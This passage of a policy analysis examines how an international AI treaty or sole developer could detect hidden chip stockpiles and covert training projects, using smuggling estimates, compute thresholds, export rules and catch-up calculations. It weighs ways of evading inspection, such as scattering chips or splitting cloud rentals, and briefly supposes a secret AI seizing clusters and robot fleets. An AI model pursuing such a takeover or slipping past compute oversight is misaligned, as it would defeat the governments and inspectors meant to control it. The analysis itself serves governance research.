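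The project's supplement on covert projects considers a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It gives an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could keep without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of this interval. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the story, a hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The designers expect improved technology, such as lie detectors, to allow great confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without it they are less sure, but they still think someone would very likely detect a project of this size.

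These percentages are much lower than the 3 per cent in Epoch AI's smuggling study, but the numbers of chips are about the same. The percentages differ because the world total is growing quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. A stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents was 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025 and would be only a third of 1 per cent of 200 million. A smaller share makes a hidden project less likely to overtake everyone else, but it doesn't help enforce a fixed compute threshold, since even 200,000 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

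The interval depends on the favourable assumptions that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China prepares for only one year. Smugglers have been operating for longer than that, and a government that expected a treaty could start setting chips aside before talks began. American companies' records also do not cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A share of that size is still large compared with the interval's upper end of 1.4 per cent, so inspectors would need Huawei's production records as well. *Introducing Plan A* does assume that both countries would send auditors into the chip factories.

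### From export controls to a treaty

Most of the chips in Epoch AI's count are hidden from the United States but not from China. The sellers advertise, and Chinese companies seem to use the chips in ordinary commercial work. If China joined a treaty that offered an amnesty, many owners could declare their chips. The 660,000 figure is therefore an estimate of how many chips got past a sales ban, and it could be far too high as an estimate of how many would stay undeclared after a treaty.

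A treaty would also bring in people and records that export controls lack. Treaty inspectors could enter data centres in China, which American officials can't do, and compare the chips there with the serial numbers of those Nvidia had sold. Manufacturers can also do a good deal when they have a reason to. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Supplier checks alone are less effective. Epoch AI lists one $120 million order among its cases of diversion, even though the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory site visit by Nvidia.

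Other differences would make a treaty harder to enforce. Smugglers need customers, so reporters could phone them and ask for prices. A government building a secret cluster would not advertise, and it could threaten anyone who talked. It would also have much more money than smugglers do. Scher and Thiergart design their methods to withstand states that spend billions of dollars on evading them. The comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records worked because China had no reason to conceal the imports. A government breaking a treaty would falsify its records or leave the chips out of them.

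Epoch AI's detection rate is easy to misread here. It is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light, and not the chance of catching a particular project. Suppose that a government collected its chips in ten purchases and that investigators had a 25 per cent chance of noticing each one. If the chances were independent, the probability of noticing at least one purchase would be

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94.

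Discovering one chip purchase may not lead anyone to the cluster, and the discovery may come late. Epoch AI chose a fairly high detection rate partly because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments, but by then those chips have arrived. However, governments may know about shipments before the public does. American officials had put some of Supermicro's shipments on hold long before the indictment became public.

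The supply chain for new AI chips is about as concentrated as any industry's, and the United States has great influence over it, yet hundreds of thousands of chips were diverted after leaving the factory despite export controls. A treaty that controlled production but did not track each chip to its destination would be open to the same kind of diversion.

### Whether a sole developer would change the figures

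None of these estimates depends on who may lawfully build AI. Epoch AI's estimate depends on sellers, prosecutions and detection rates; Koopmanschap and Barten's on production records and the size of cooling equipment; and the AI Futures Project's on how well two governments can trace existing chips. A cluster draws the same power whether AI development is limited to one developer or halted. An international body would start with the same estimates of chips hidden before the treaty began, whether it was the sole developer or only a verifier.

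Exclusivity could reduce later chip diversion if the developer held every large cluster and was the only lawful large buyer. Supermicro's front company and Megaspeed both obtained their chips through orders that looked lawful. Without such orders, smugglers would have to steal chips from the factory, a delivery or the developer itself, or combine many small purchases, as the Chinese universities' contracts suggest they could. MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI" would leave the present smuggling routes open. A halt could close them without a sole developer if the agreement required every new chip to go to a monitored site.

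Owners would have a stronger reason to hide their clusters if a sole developer took over all the large ones than if a verifier-only body let them keep running existing AI, because declaring a cluster would mean losing it rather than just accepting inspectors. About 3.4 million of the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. If one in twenty of these were hidden, that would be about 170,000 chips. Generous compensation would reduce that number, but it would matter little to a government that wanted the chips for a secret project.

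Long negotiations could also make the initial hidden stock larger. The AI Futures Project assumes a cheater has one year to prepare. Governments setting up a sole developer would have to agree on its ownership, voting rules, location and distribution of benefits as well as on inspection, and each extra month of talks would give a cheater more time to buy chips legally and hide them. Governments could reduce this risk by counting chips and controlling new sales before they agreed on the other terms.

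## How long a hidden project would need, and whether a lead makes up for weak detection

Supporters of a sole developer could accept these estimates of hidden chips and still argue that small secret projects don't matter. A body with most of the world's computing power might stay so far ahead that no hidden rival could threaten it, even if its inspectors took years to find a breach or missed a few altogether. A verifier-only body enforcing a halt has no such lead. If this argument is right, exclusivity greatly reduces the need for inspection. Whether it is right depends on how long a hidden project would need and what it is trying to achieve.

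### Crossing the threshold and catching up

Suppose that a hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, therefore takes

10^27 / (5 × 10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days. At the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals, the run would take 83 minutes. Once the chips are working, inspectors have little or no time to prevent the breach. They have to find the project earlier, while its staff are still collecting and installing the chips.

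If the lawful frontier has 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the hidden project, it can complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the same 58 days. With unchanged methods, the hidden project would need 200 times as long, or nearly 32 years, to do as much, even though it could break the law within two months.

How well a large lead protects against a hidden project depends on the danger. A government that wants military dominance has to overtake the sole developer or come close, so a large lead helps defend against it. But someone who wants help designing a pathogen needs only a system good enough for that, and a careless team could lose control of an AI that is well behind the sole developer's. A better system elsewhere would not undo either harm, although it might help to develop vaccines or repair vulnerable software beforehand. If the compute threshold marks the level at which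 AI becomes dangerous in itself, the harm may begin on day 58, however far ahead the lawful developer is.

### The estimate of more than a decade

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of how long catching up would take. *Introducing Plan A* considers a China that has hidden 1.5 per cent of its computing power and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The paper estimates that it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before that AI could give China a decisive advantage by setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster.

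Behind this lies an estimate of how much a shortage of chips slows research. AI developers need computing power to run experiments, to run the AI systems that help with the research, and to train the final model. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone from the project's side adds that a hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds for a thirtyfold cut, the slowdown is

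6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14.

The hidden project would then take about 14 years, with an interval of 6 to 22, to do work that would have taken a leading company one year. This agrees with "north of a decade" if the companies were about a year from their goal when the deal began. If they were three months from it, the hidden project would need about three and a half years. A comment from the project's side under *additional research for plan a* makes a similar point, that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep into the intelligence explosion.

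A long delay also gives inspectors more chances to find the project. If their chance were 10 per cent each year, and the years were independent, they would have a 77 per cent chance of finding it within 14 years but only 34 per cent within four. This is the strongest argument for letting a lead make up for weak detection. The calculation is probably too generous, because a project that has survived its first few years may be one that inspectors are unlikely ever to find. But a project that lasts 14 years will probably need replacement chips, and buying them is risky.

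The comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also reports that the Plan A modelling found about a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project would reach the level of the best human experts undetected before 2040. This figure already accounts for detection, so it doesn't show how much a lead would help without inspectors. It is also twice the 5 per cent chance of success that Gan used as an example of a strict limit. The commenter estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040, so the deal's designers have more reason to fear an open breakdown than a secret one.

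### What carries over to a single developer

The plan behind these estimates has many AI developers rather than one. Plan A, set out in full in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train models in monitored data centres. The United States and China would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible", because a few company heads or one president could end up controlling armies of geniuses.

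The AI Futures Project lists a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might compete with its own. This would be an international project at the frontier, with regulation to keep everyone else substantially behind. But nobody has yet written a scenario for it in comparable detail, so there is no equivalent estimate for a sole developer.

Estimates of how long a hidden project would need, based on its chips, change little when there is only one lawful developer. A hidden project with 500,000 chips would work no faster if its lawful rivals belonged to one organisation instead of twenty. The AI Futures Project expects that monitoring what people ask AI systems to do would stop a hidden project from using lawful expert-level AI for its research, and a sole developer could monitor its own services in this way.

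The assumption about algorithms may not apply to a sole developer. Because Plan A makes research public, a hidden project gets new methods at once, including those that governments have forbidden companies to use. The designers accept this and try to slow the discovery of new methods instead, so that most progress comes from building more chips. As a reply under *additional research for plan a* puts it, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. A sole developer could publish much less. If the developer kept its methods secret, a hidden project would fall further behind than under Plan A, but outsiders would find it harder to check what the developer was doing.

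The leads in the actual proposals are also less certain than a ratio of 200 suggests. MacAskill's project would have training runs three to ten times larger than those of outsiders. If methods improve threefold a year, and outsiders benefit from this while the project makes no progress, they could make up for the difference in about one to two years. MAGIC would start from models about as capable as GPT-4, so at first it would have no lead over anyone with a copy of such a model.

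### Whether a lawful frontier makes hidden projects less dangerous

In the online replies to *AI 2040*, one commenter asked why governments willing to sign Plan A would not dismantle the chip industry instead. They could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use, and disperse the engineers. The commenter expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement if it failed.

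A writer from the project's side replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but raised the problem of hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little advantage while lawful companies had far more, but it might gain a great deal in a world without an AI industry. The writer imagined a 2040 in which negotiations over restarting AI are still dragging on. The secret team has made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else has anything comparable. The writer did not think it obvious which world would be safer.

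The commenter was less afraid of such a project. The commenter thought that spies were more than 70 per cent likely to discover it, and that governments that had blown up their own factories would very likely bomb it. AI chips also seemed to last only about five years, and the project could not buy new ones. Even if the project succeeded, it would then have to build robots, factories and weapons where everyone could see them. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret AI that was smarter than the lawful ones could try to take control of huge clusters and an existing army of robots and drones.

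Another participant argued that fear of AI would not keep governments honest. Each government could still gain by having an AI somewhat more powerful than the agreed limit, so more fearful governments would agree to a lower limit and then cheat on it. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would benefit from cheating.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the commenter's side more support. Its author, Tom Davidson, compares chips accumulated under an agreement to dry wood in the path of a fire. Plan A would increase the world's computing power about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. He calculates that one starting in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one starting in 2030, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times faster.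 An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040.

Growth of this kind makes hidden chips less of a threat and lawful chips more of one. A hidden stock that began at 0.25 per cent of the world's total would be 0.0025 per cent after the first hundredfold increase. But anyone who seized the lawful clusters could move so fast that inspectors would have days rather than years to react. To address this, Plan A proposes that each side place its data centres where the other can destroy them. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy the other side's data centres, since it would lose its own in return and the cheat might already have copied its model elsewhere.

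This disagreement is partly about how fast a hidden project could move and partly about how much it would gain. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about nine and a half months, whether the AI industry has been dismantled or lawful frontier development continues. Dismantling the industry would deprive the project of new chips, other people's discoveries and lawful products to copy. Continued lawful development would supply all three, but the project would gain less by succeeding.

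The argument for a lawful frontier is therefore strongest against a government seeking dominance, and even there it holds only if the lawful developer is willing and able to use its advantage. The argument for dismantling is stronger against accidents and against a rebellion inside the lawful system. Its weak point is the 70 per cent chance of detection, which is a guess and, even if correct, would leave a 30 per cent chance that the project went undiscovered.

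Davidson describes the danger that, under Plan A, more and more companies and countries acquire enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion. A monopoly on large clusters would reduce this danger because only one organisation would have enough. But the explosion would be just as fast if that organisation started it, or if a member state took over its buildings and did so.

### Better algorithms

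A ratio of chips measures a lead only if both sides use equally good methods. Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses a definition in which a gain of two means that the method reaches the same result with half the computation. The paper quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. If a hidden project learned of ten small gains and two medium ones, and their effects multiplied in full, it would need about 25 times less computation. One gain of 10 would help it as much as 4.5 million more H100s.

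Such gains also make it worth waiting. Consider again the hidden project that would need 32 years to match a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If methods improve threefold each year and it waits w years before it starts, it finishes after

w + 32/3^w years.

Waiting a little over three years gives the shortest total time, about four years. The table gives the shortest total time for hidden stocks of different sizes. The smallest and largest stocks in the table are the ends of the interval in the supplement to Plan A.

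| Hidden H100-equivalents | Methods do not improve | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 79 years | 11 years | 5.0 years |
| 500,000 | 32 years | 8.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.8 million | 5.7 years | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |

These are times to reach the lawful frontier's starting level, and the frontier may have advanced by then. They also assume that every improvement reaches the project at once and that its chips do not wear out. The calculation covers a single training run, not the experiments before it, so it favours the hidden project more than the AI Futures Project's modelling does. Even so, the table suggests that slowing the spread of new methods can delay the project more than finding half its chips. With 500,000 chips, reducing the improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold more than doubles the time.

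How much a small project can use other people's methods is disputed. One participant in the replies to *AI 2040* thinks that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it helps only those with a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's researchers tested a similar hypothesis by adding well-known improvements to a model with about 165 million weights and measuring the gain. A test at that size can show which improvements help a small user, but not directly how much they help at the frontier. Barnett found that researchers developed many improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, but this doesn't resolve the dispute either, because a method discovered with little computing power can still be useful only in a very large run.

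Others fear a discovery that makes scale unimportant. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought that researchers would probably find, and publish, a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The project replied that such sudden breakthroughs seem to be rare, and that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. If one did occur, the lead and chip counting would both be of little use. Gradual progress could have the same effect more slowly. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous system.

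Forethought suggests three ways to keep software progress from helping covert projects. Lawful developers could improve their security, prefer methods that work only at large scale, and design their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. Designing them together would be easier for a sole developer than for dozens of companies, since a sole developer could order all its chips to one design. It would also have fewer places to guard, though a single leak would reveal more.

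Governments may find it hard to slow research in other ways. A commenter on *AI 2040* imagined 200 regulators trying to work out whether an Indian company's new training data had made its model smarter, while academics wrote to them about bias and environmental harm. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, and trusted governments much more to control chips and factories, because these are physical objects. A sole developer would not have to ask other companies what they had discovered, but it would still have to stop research elsewhere.

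### Scattered training and downloadable models

A project that scatters its chips to hide them can still use them all in a single training run. Suppose the 500,000 chips are split among 100 buildings, with 5,000 in each, and are training the trillion-weight model from the earlier example. A connection of ten gigabits a second can carry one full exchange of corrections in about 13 minutes. Four exchanges a day would add only about two days to the 58-day run.

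The main drawback of scattered training is that groups of chips that work alone for six hours develop different versions of the model, which wastes some of their work. Even if half of it were wasted, the run would take about four months. That delay is small for a project that expects to need years, and it might be worth accepting if smaller buildings helped the project avoid inspectors. Scattered training also lowers inspectors' chance of finding the project in any one year, which weakens the claim that a long catch-up time lets them work slowly.

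A hidden project can shorten its training run by starting from a good published model, if one exists, instead of random weights. The share of time this saves depends on how far the frontier is ahead of that model. If the published model already contains 5 × 10^26 FLOP of useful training and the target is 10^27, the run falls from 58 days to 29. If the target is 2 × 10^29, the same model saves only about a month out of 32 years. Published models therefore help a cheat most when the lawful developer has stopped at a level not far above them.

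Downloadable models can help a hidden project with research at any distance, by writing code, producing training data and running experiments. One reply to *AI 2040* objected that Plan A wrongly assumes newly published techniques will not make existing downloadable models dangerous. A sole developer would face the same problem, because it could forbid new releases but could not recall existing copies. Keeping its methods secret would at least leave the owners of those copies with fewer techniques for improving them. A hidden project would save far more time if it stole or copied the developer's own models.

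### A monopoly that exists in order to go slowly

A sole developer can also lose its lead by choosing to pause. Supporters of a monopoly want one chiefly so that the developer can stop and test a system without fear of being overtaken, but a hidden project can keep working during the pause.

If the AI Futures Project's estimates are right, and a hidden project would work 14 times more slowly than a leading company once did, the developer could work at a tenth of that company's speed and still extend its lead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a way to slow down gradually. Companies would report how they use their chips, and in one example the share spent on making AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent. If a sole developer and its hidden rival both began at 66 per cent and only the developer made the cut, its advantage would fall from 200:1 to about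 60:1.

Slowing the leader may also slow its followers. Kokotajlo said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. A hidden project that relied on leaked methods and copied products would have less to take from a cautious developer. A project with its own capable researchers, or AI systems that could replace them, would be less affected.

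The developer would lose its lead sooner by stopping completely than by advancing slowly. If it pauses when it is ahead by one year of a leading company's work, the hidden project catches up in about 14 years on the central estimate and in about six at the lower end of the interval. If it is ahead by only three months of work, the lower figure is about a year and a half. MAGIC would not resume development until its scientists had shown that their present systems were safe, and nobody knows how long that would take. The MIRI researchers think it could take decades, which is longer than any of these leads would last.

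The developer would then have to choose between building a system it had not shown to be safe and letting its lead run out. Competing companies face much the same choice now, but this developer couldn't see its competitor. It would have to guess how many chips were hidden and how good the secret team's methods were. If detection were weak, a cautious guess would have to allow for a large and capable project, and staff who wanted to go faster could always argue that nobody had ruled one out. The developer might therefore race even if no secret project existed.

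The exclusive developer could instead stop training and keep its chips ready. With 200 times the computing power of a hidden project, it might overtake the project quickly even after a long pause. But it would have to know about the project before deciding to resume, and resuming in a hurry would give up the caution that governments created the monopoly to ensure. Detection would therefore have to come early enough to leave time for careful training.

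Even a developer that never paused would need inspectors to know how large its lead was. The ratio of 200 assumes that the hidden project has 500,000 chips. The ratio falls to 36 if the project has 2.8 million, the upper end of the interval in the supplement to Plan A. That interval assumes that governments trace chips competently worldwide. Without such tracing, the developer could not tell whether it was ahead by decades or by a few years.

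## Companies, and countries that do not join

Inspectors find it hardest to trace chips where they have no direct authority. A treaty binds only the governments that sign it, so an international body has no power over a country that stays out and has power over a company only through that company's government. Yet companies do most frontier training, and China, which might well stay out of an American-led monopoly, has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. Verification could cover much less of the world if a few governments could control both the companies and the countries that stay out from outside.

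### From the treaty to the company

A government that joined a monopoly would have to pass a law against frontier training and give a regulator the means to enforce it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a law could develop from existing duties. Companies would first notify the regulator of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. With a sole developer, the regulator would refuse nearly every request, but it would still need to find out whether anyone had trained without asking.

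A firm can train a model on rented chips, so cloud companies would report which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Belfield would also give auditors anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one proposal he cites, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be running unreported training, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Anonymous reports protect customers, but they would not reveal a customer who split one training run among several cloud companies. Detecting this would require someone to match customer names across all of those companies.

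Verification is easier because few companies are involved. Belfield wrote in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on the five or ten largest AI companies, and that a register of chip sales could begin with reports from six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each later sale would be added to the register, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Smaller cloud companies such as Megaspeed have since become one of the main places where chips go missing, so reports from those six would no longer be enough.

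Regulators also need whistleblowers. An engineer who reports an illegal training run may be fired or, in some countries, imprisoned, and only national law can prevent either. A treaty would therefore have to require each member to protect whistleblowers. It should also let them report directly to the international body, because their own government may be behind the run.

Companies are easier to deter than governments. A regulator can fine a company, prosecute its directors and, as Belfield suggests, stop it from buying advanced chips, which would end its business in frontier AI. If that loss were ten times the gain from cheating, the deterrence condition would require only a 9 per cent chance of detection. This calculation does not hold if the government does not want to punish the company, perhaps because the company is working for it.

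Someone must therefore check the governments as well. Belfield contrasts two ways to do this. An international body can certify whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, or it can monitor individual firms and facilities, as the IAEA does. Certification takes fewer inspectors, but it could easily miss a training run that a national regulator had agreed to overlook. A sole developer has no advantage here over a body that only verifies, since neither has its own police force.

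### Renting chips in another country

National enforcement is weakest when the company is in one country and the chips are in another. American export controls left this gap open for years. Selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad has required a licence since November 2023, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Renting the chips to them did not. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, that export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. BIS repeated this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not get a licence to put Nvidia chips in its own building in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a neighbouring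 data centre.

The gap became very large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (the median, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they get from any other source. The analyst considers this the least certain part of his overall estimate. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

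BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026. BIS (2026) described the purpose as keeping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Under the new rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence if they have "knowledge" that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the parent company is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores a little over 15,800, so the limit is

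12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the rate used throughout, 760 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 104 years to reach 10^27. A similar treaty limit would be strict enough for MacAskill's threshold but far too loose for the one in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals.

The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning networked to work as one. It also covers owners who put chips to a different use after buying them, and it gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. Joining them for one training run might make the sites "linked", though none of the companies would necessarily know. Together the 7,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days, if slow connections between the sites did not delay the run.

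Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that, under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Chips that run recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt, so enforcers must know both who the tenant is and what it is using the chips for.

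The market reacted within weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. They also note that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

A treaty would handle rented chips differently, because its ban on frontier training would apply to customers of any nationality. In a member country, inspectors checking how a data centre uses its chips could catch a foreign customer as easily as a local one. The danger would come from data centres in countries outside the treaty and from customers who split their orders among providers. If a sole developer held every large cluster, it would be the only large provider and could add up each customer's use itself. Otherwise it would depend on the same customer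 reports as a body that only did verification.

### What outsiders can learn without consent

The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on what diplomats called "national technical means". Belfield lists these as satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, none of which needed the other side's permission.

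Governments could watch a non-member's AI industry in similar ways, using satellite images, chip companies' sales records and trade statistics. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China, because many servers travel through other countries.

Such evidence can put an upper limit on what a country is able to train. One H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the number of chips needed to reach a threshold T within a year is

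N = T / (1.26 × 10^22).

For 10^27 FLOP, N is about 79,000 chips. Sales records alone could clear a country that has far fewer, without inspections there. For 10^24 FLOP, N is 79 chips, or about ten servers, and sales records could clear hardly any country with a technology industry. How much of the world needs inspectors therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Better training methods would lower the threshold, so sales records could clear fewer countries. Each country's count would also have to include rented chips and chips pooled with other countries.

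Outside observers can learn much less about what a country with plenty of chips is doing. Satellites cannot distinguish training from other work, and the sensors and network taps that might do so need the operator's cooperation. Chips made at home can also be hard to count. ChinaTalk's analyst could estimate China's production largely because the manufacturers report their sales, and a government preparing a secret project could stop them from publishing those figures. Spies might fill some of these gaps, but a government may be unable to share their evidence with other countries.

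### Whether controlling the chip supply is enough

The best argument against worldwide inspection is that nobody can do much frontier training without chips that only a few countries know how to make. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on this. It is modelled on a clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports when the receiving country does not comply with IAEA safeguards. Supplier countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips to a country only if an International AI Agency had found its regulation of frontier AI compliant. A country that failed could try again later.

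Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part. Belfield notes that many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. These suppliers would also have a reason to keep the rule, because a country with lax regulation could become a "compute haven", much like a tax haven, and undercut their companies.

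Belfield's rule still requires inspection abroad, but it makes inspection a condition of sale, so countries admit inspectors because they want the chips. This is an advantage over a treaty that must first persuade every government to open its data centres. However, the rule gives no leverage over a country that already has enough chips. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within a few years. That is true for a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but it matters less for a project that only wants to cross a fixed compute threshold, since a FLOP on an old chip counts as much as one on a new chip.

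MacAskill also chose four of his founding members for their place in the supply chain. But his plan, published by Forethought, leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, would therefore be outside the treaty until it joined. The founders could use ASML's machines and Nvidia's designs to put pressure on it, and MacAskill wants suppliers outside the project to promise not to sell to countries that break its rules. Belfield includes Taiwan from the start, which gives his agreement better control of the chips but probably makes it less acceptable to China.

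MacAskill relies on conditions for non-members as well as on supply. A non-member is "in good standing" only if it has "verifiably" not tried to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked members, for instance with cyberattacks. A country with a few thousand chips could use its import records to prove it had not attempted such training, but one with several hundred thousand would have to let inspectors see what the chips were doing. The non-members that could build a rival system would therefore still need to be inspected. This inspection would come later than under Belfield's rule, which requires a country to satisfy the agency before the chips arrive.

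Either plan would need the suppliers to keep to one policy for many years, and the American record is poor. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The next administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally scrapped most of it in November 2026. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on certain chip sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters must, among other conditions, describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use, and that the computing power they sell may not exceed half of what they ship to American customers. In November the United States made it harder to rent chips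 to Chinese companies. A treaty would make such changes more difficult, but with only five suppliers, one that changed its policy could do a great deal of damage.

### A China that stays outside

A country that refuses to join and makes its own chips is the hardest case for both designs. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates, in H100-equivalents, of how much computing power China gets from each source, and what an agreement among suppliers could do about each one.

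| Source | Median estimate | Range | What suppliers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Stop new sales |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Reduce new smuggling |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Withhold machines and parts |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | End it, if host countries help |

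The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article independently reached almost the same figure by estimating how much computing power China's AI models need. The first analyst is still confident in the total only to within a factor of ten. If every rental ended, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents would remain inside China, half of them made there. One reader pointed to a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI computing power as 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speech counts operations at the same precision as the 10^15 per second used here for an H100, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

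A forbidden training run needs far fewer chips than these. A tenth of the Chinese-made stock could reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten and a half months and 10^24 FLOP in under eight hours. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as their makers promise, so the real times would probably be longer.

Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was insignificant and that a Chinese supply chain able to replace imports was years if not decades away. The first judgement no longer fits the smuggling estimates. The second still holds if China wants to match American volumes, since Huawei makes only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. DePue also detected restricted Nvidia chips used for recent Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese companies still want foreign hardware. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that these companies' models may fall as much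 as nine months behind competitors. Controlling the chip supply can therefore keep China from leading, but a country nine months behind can still build a dangerous system.

Under Belfield's rule, if China stayed outside the agreement, it could not import advanced chips, and the agency could not enter its data centres. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. Under MacAskill's rule, China could admit inspectors and keep its good standing, or refuse and lose all AI-related trade. If it refused, the project could learn about China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents only from satellites, sales records and spies.

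The MIRI agreement addresses the problem by making China one of its two leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. On these figures, verification that covered only the United States and China would delay competitors for some time, but leaving out China would make the delay very short.

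### What each kind of body can offer

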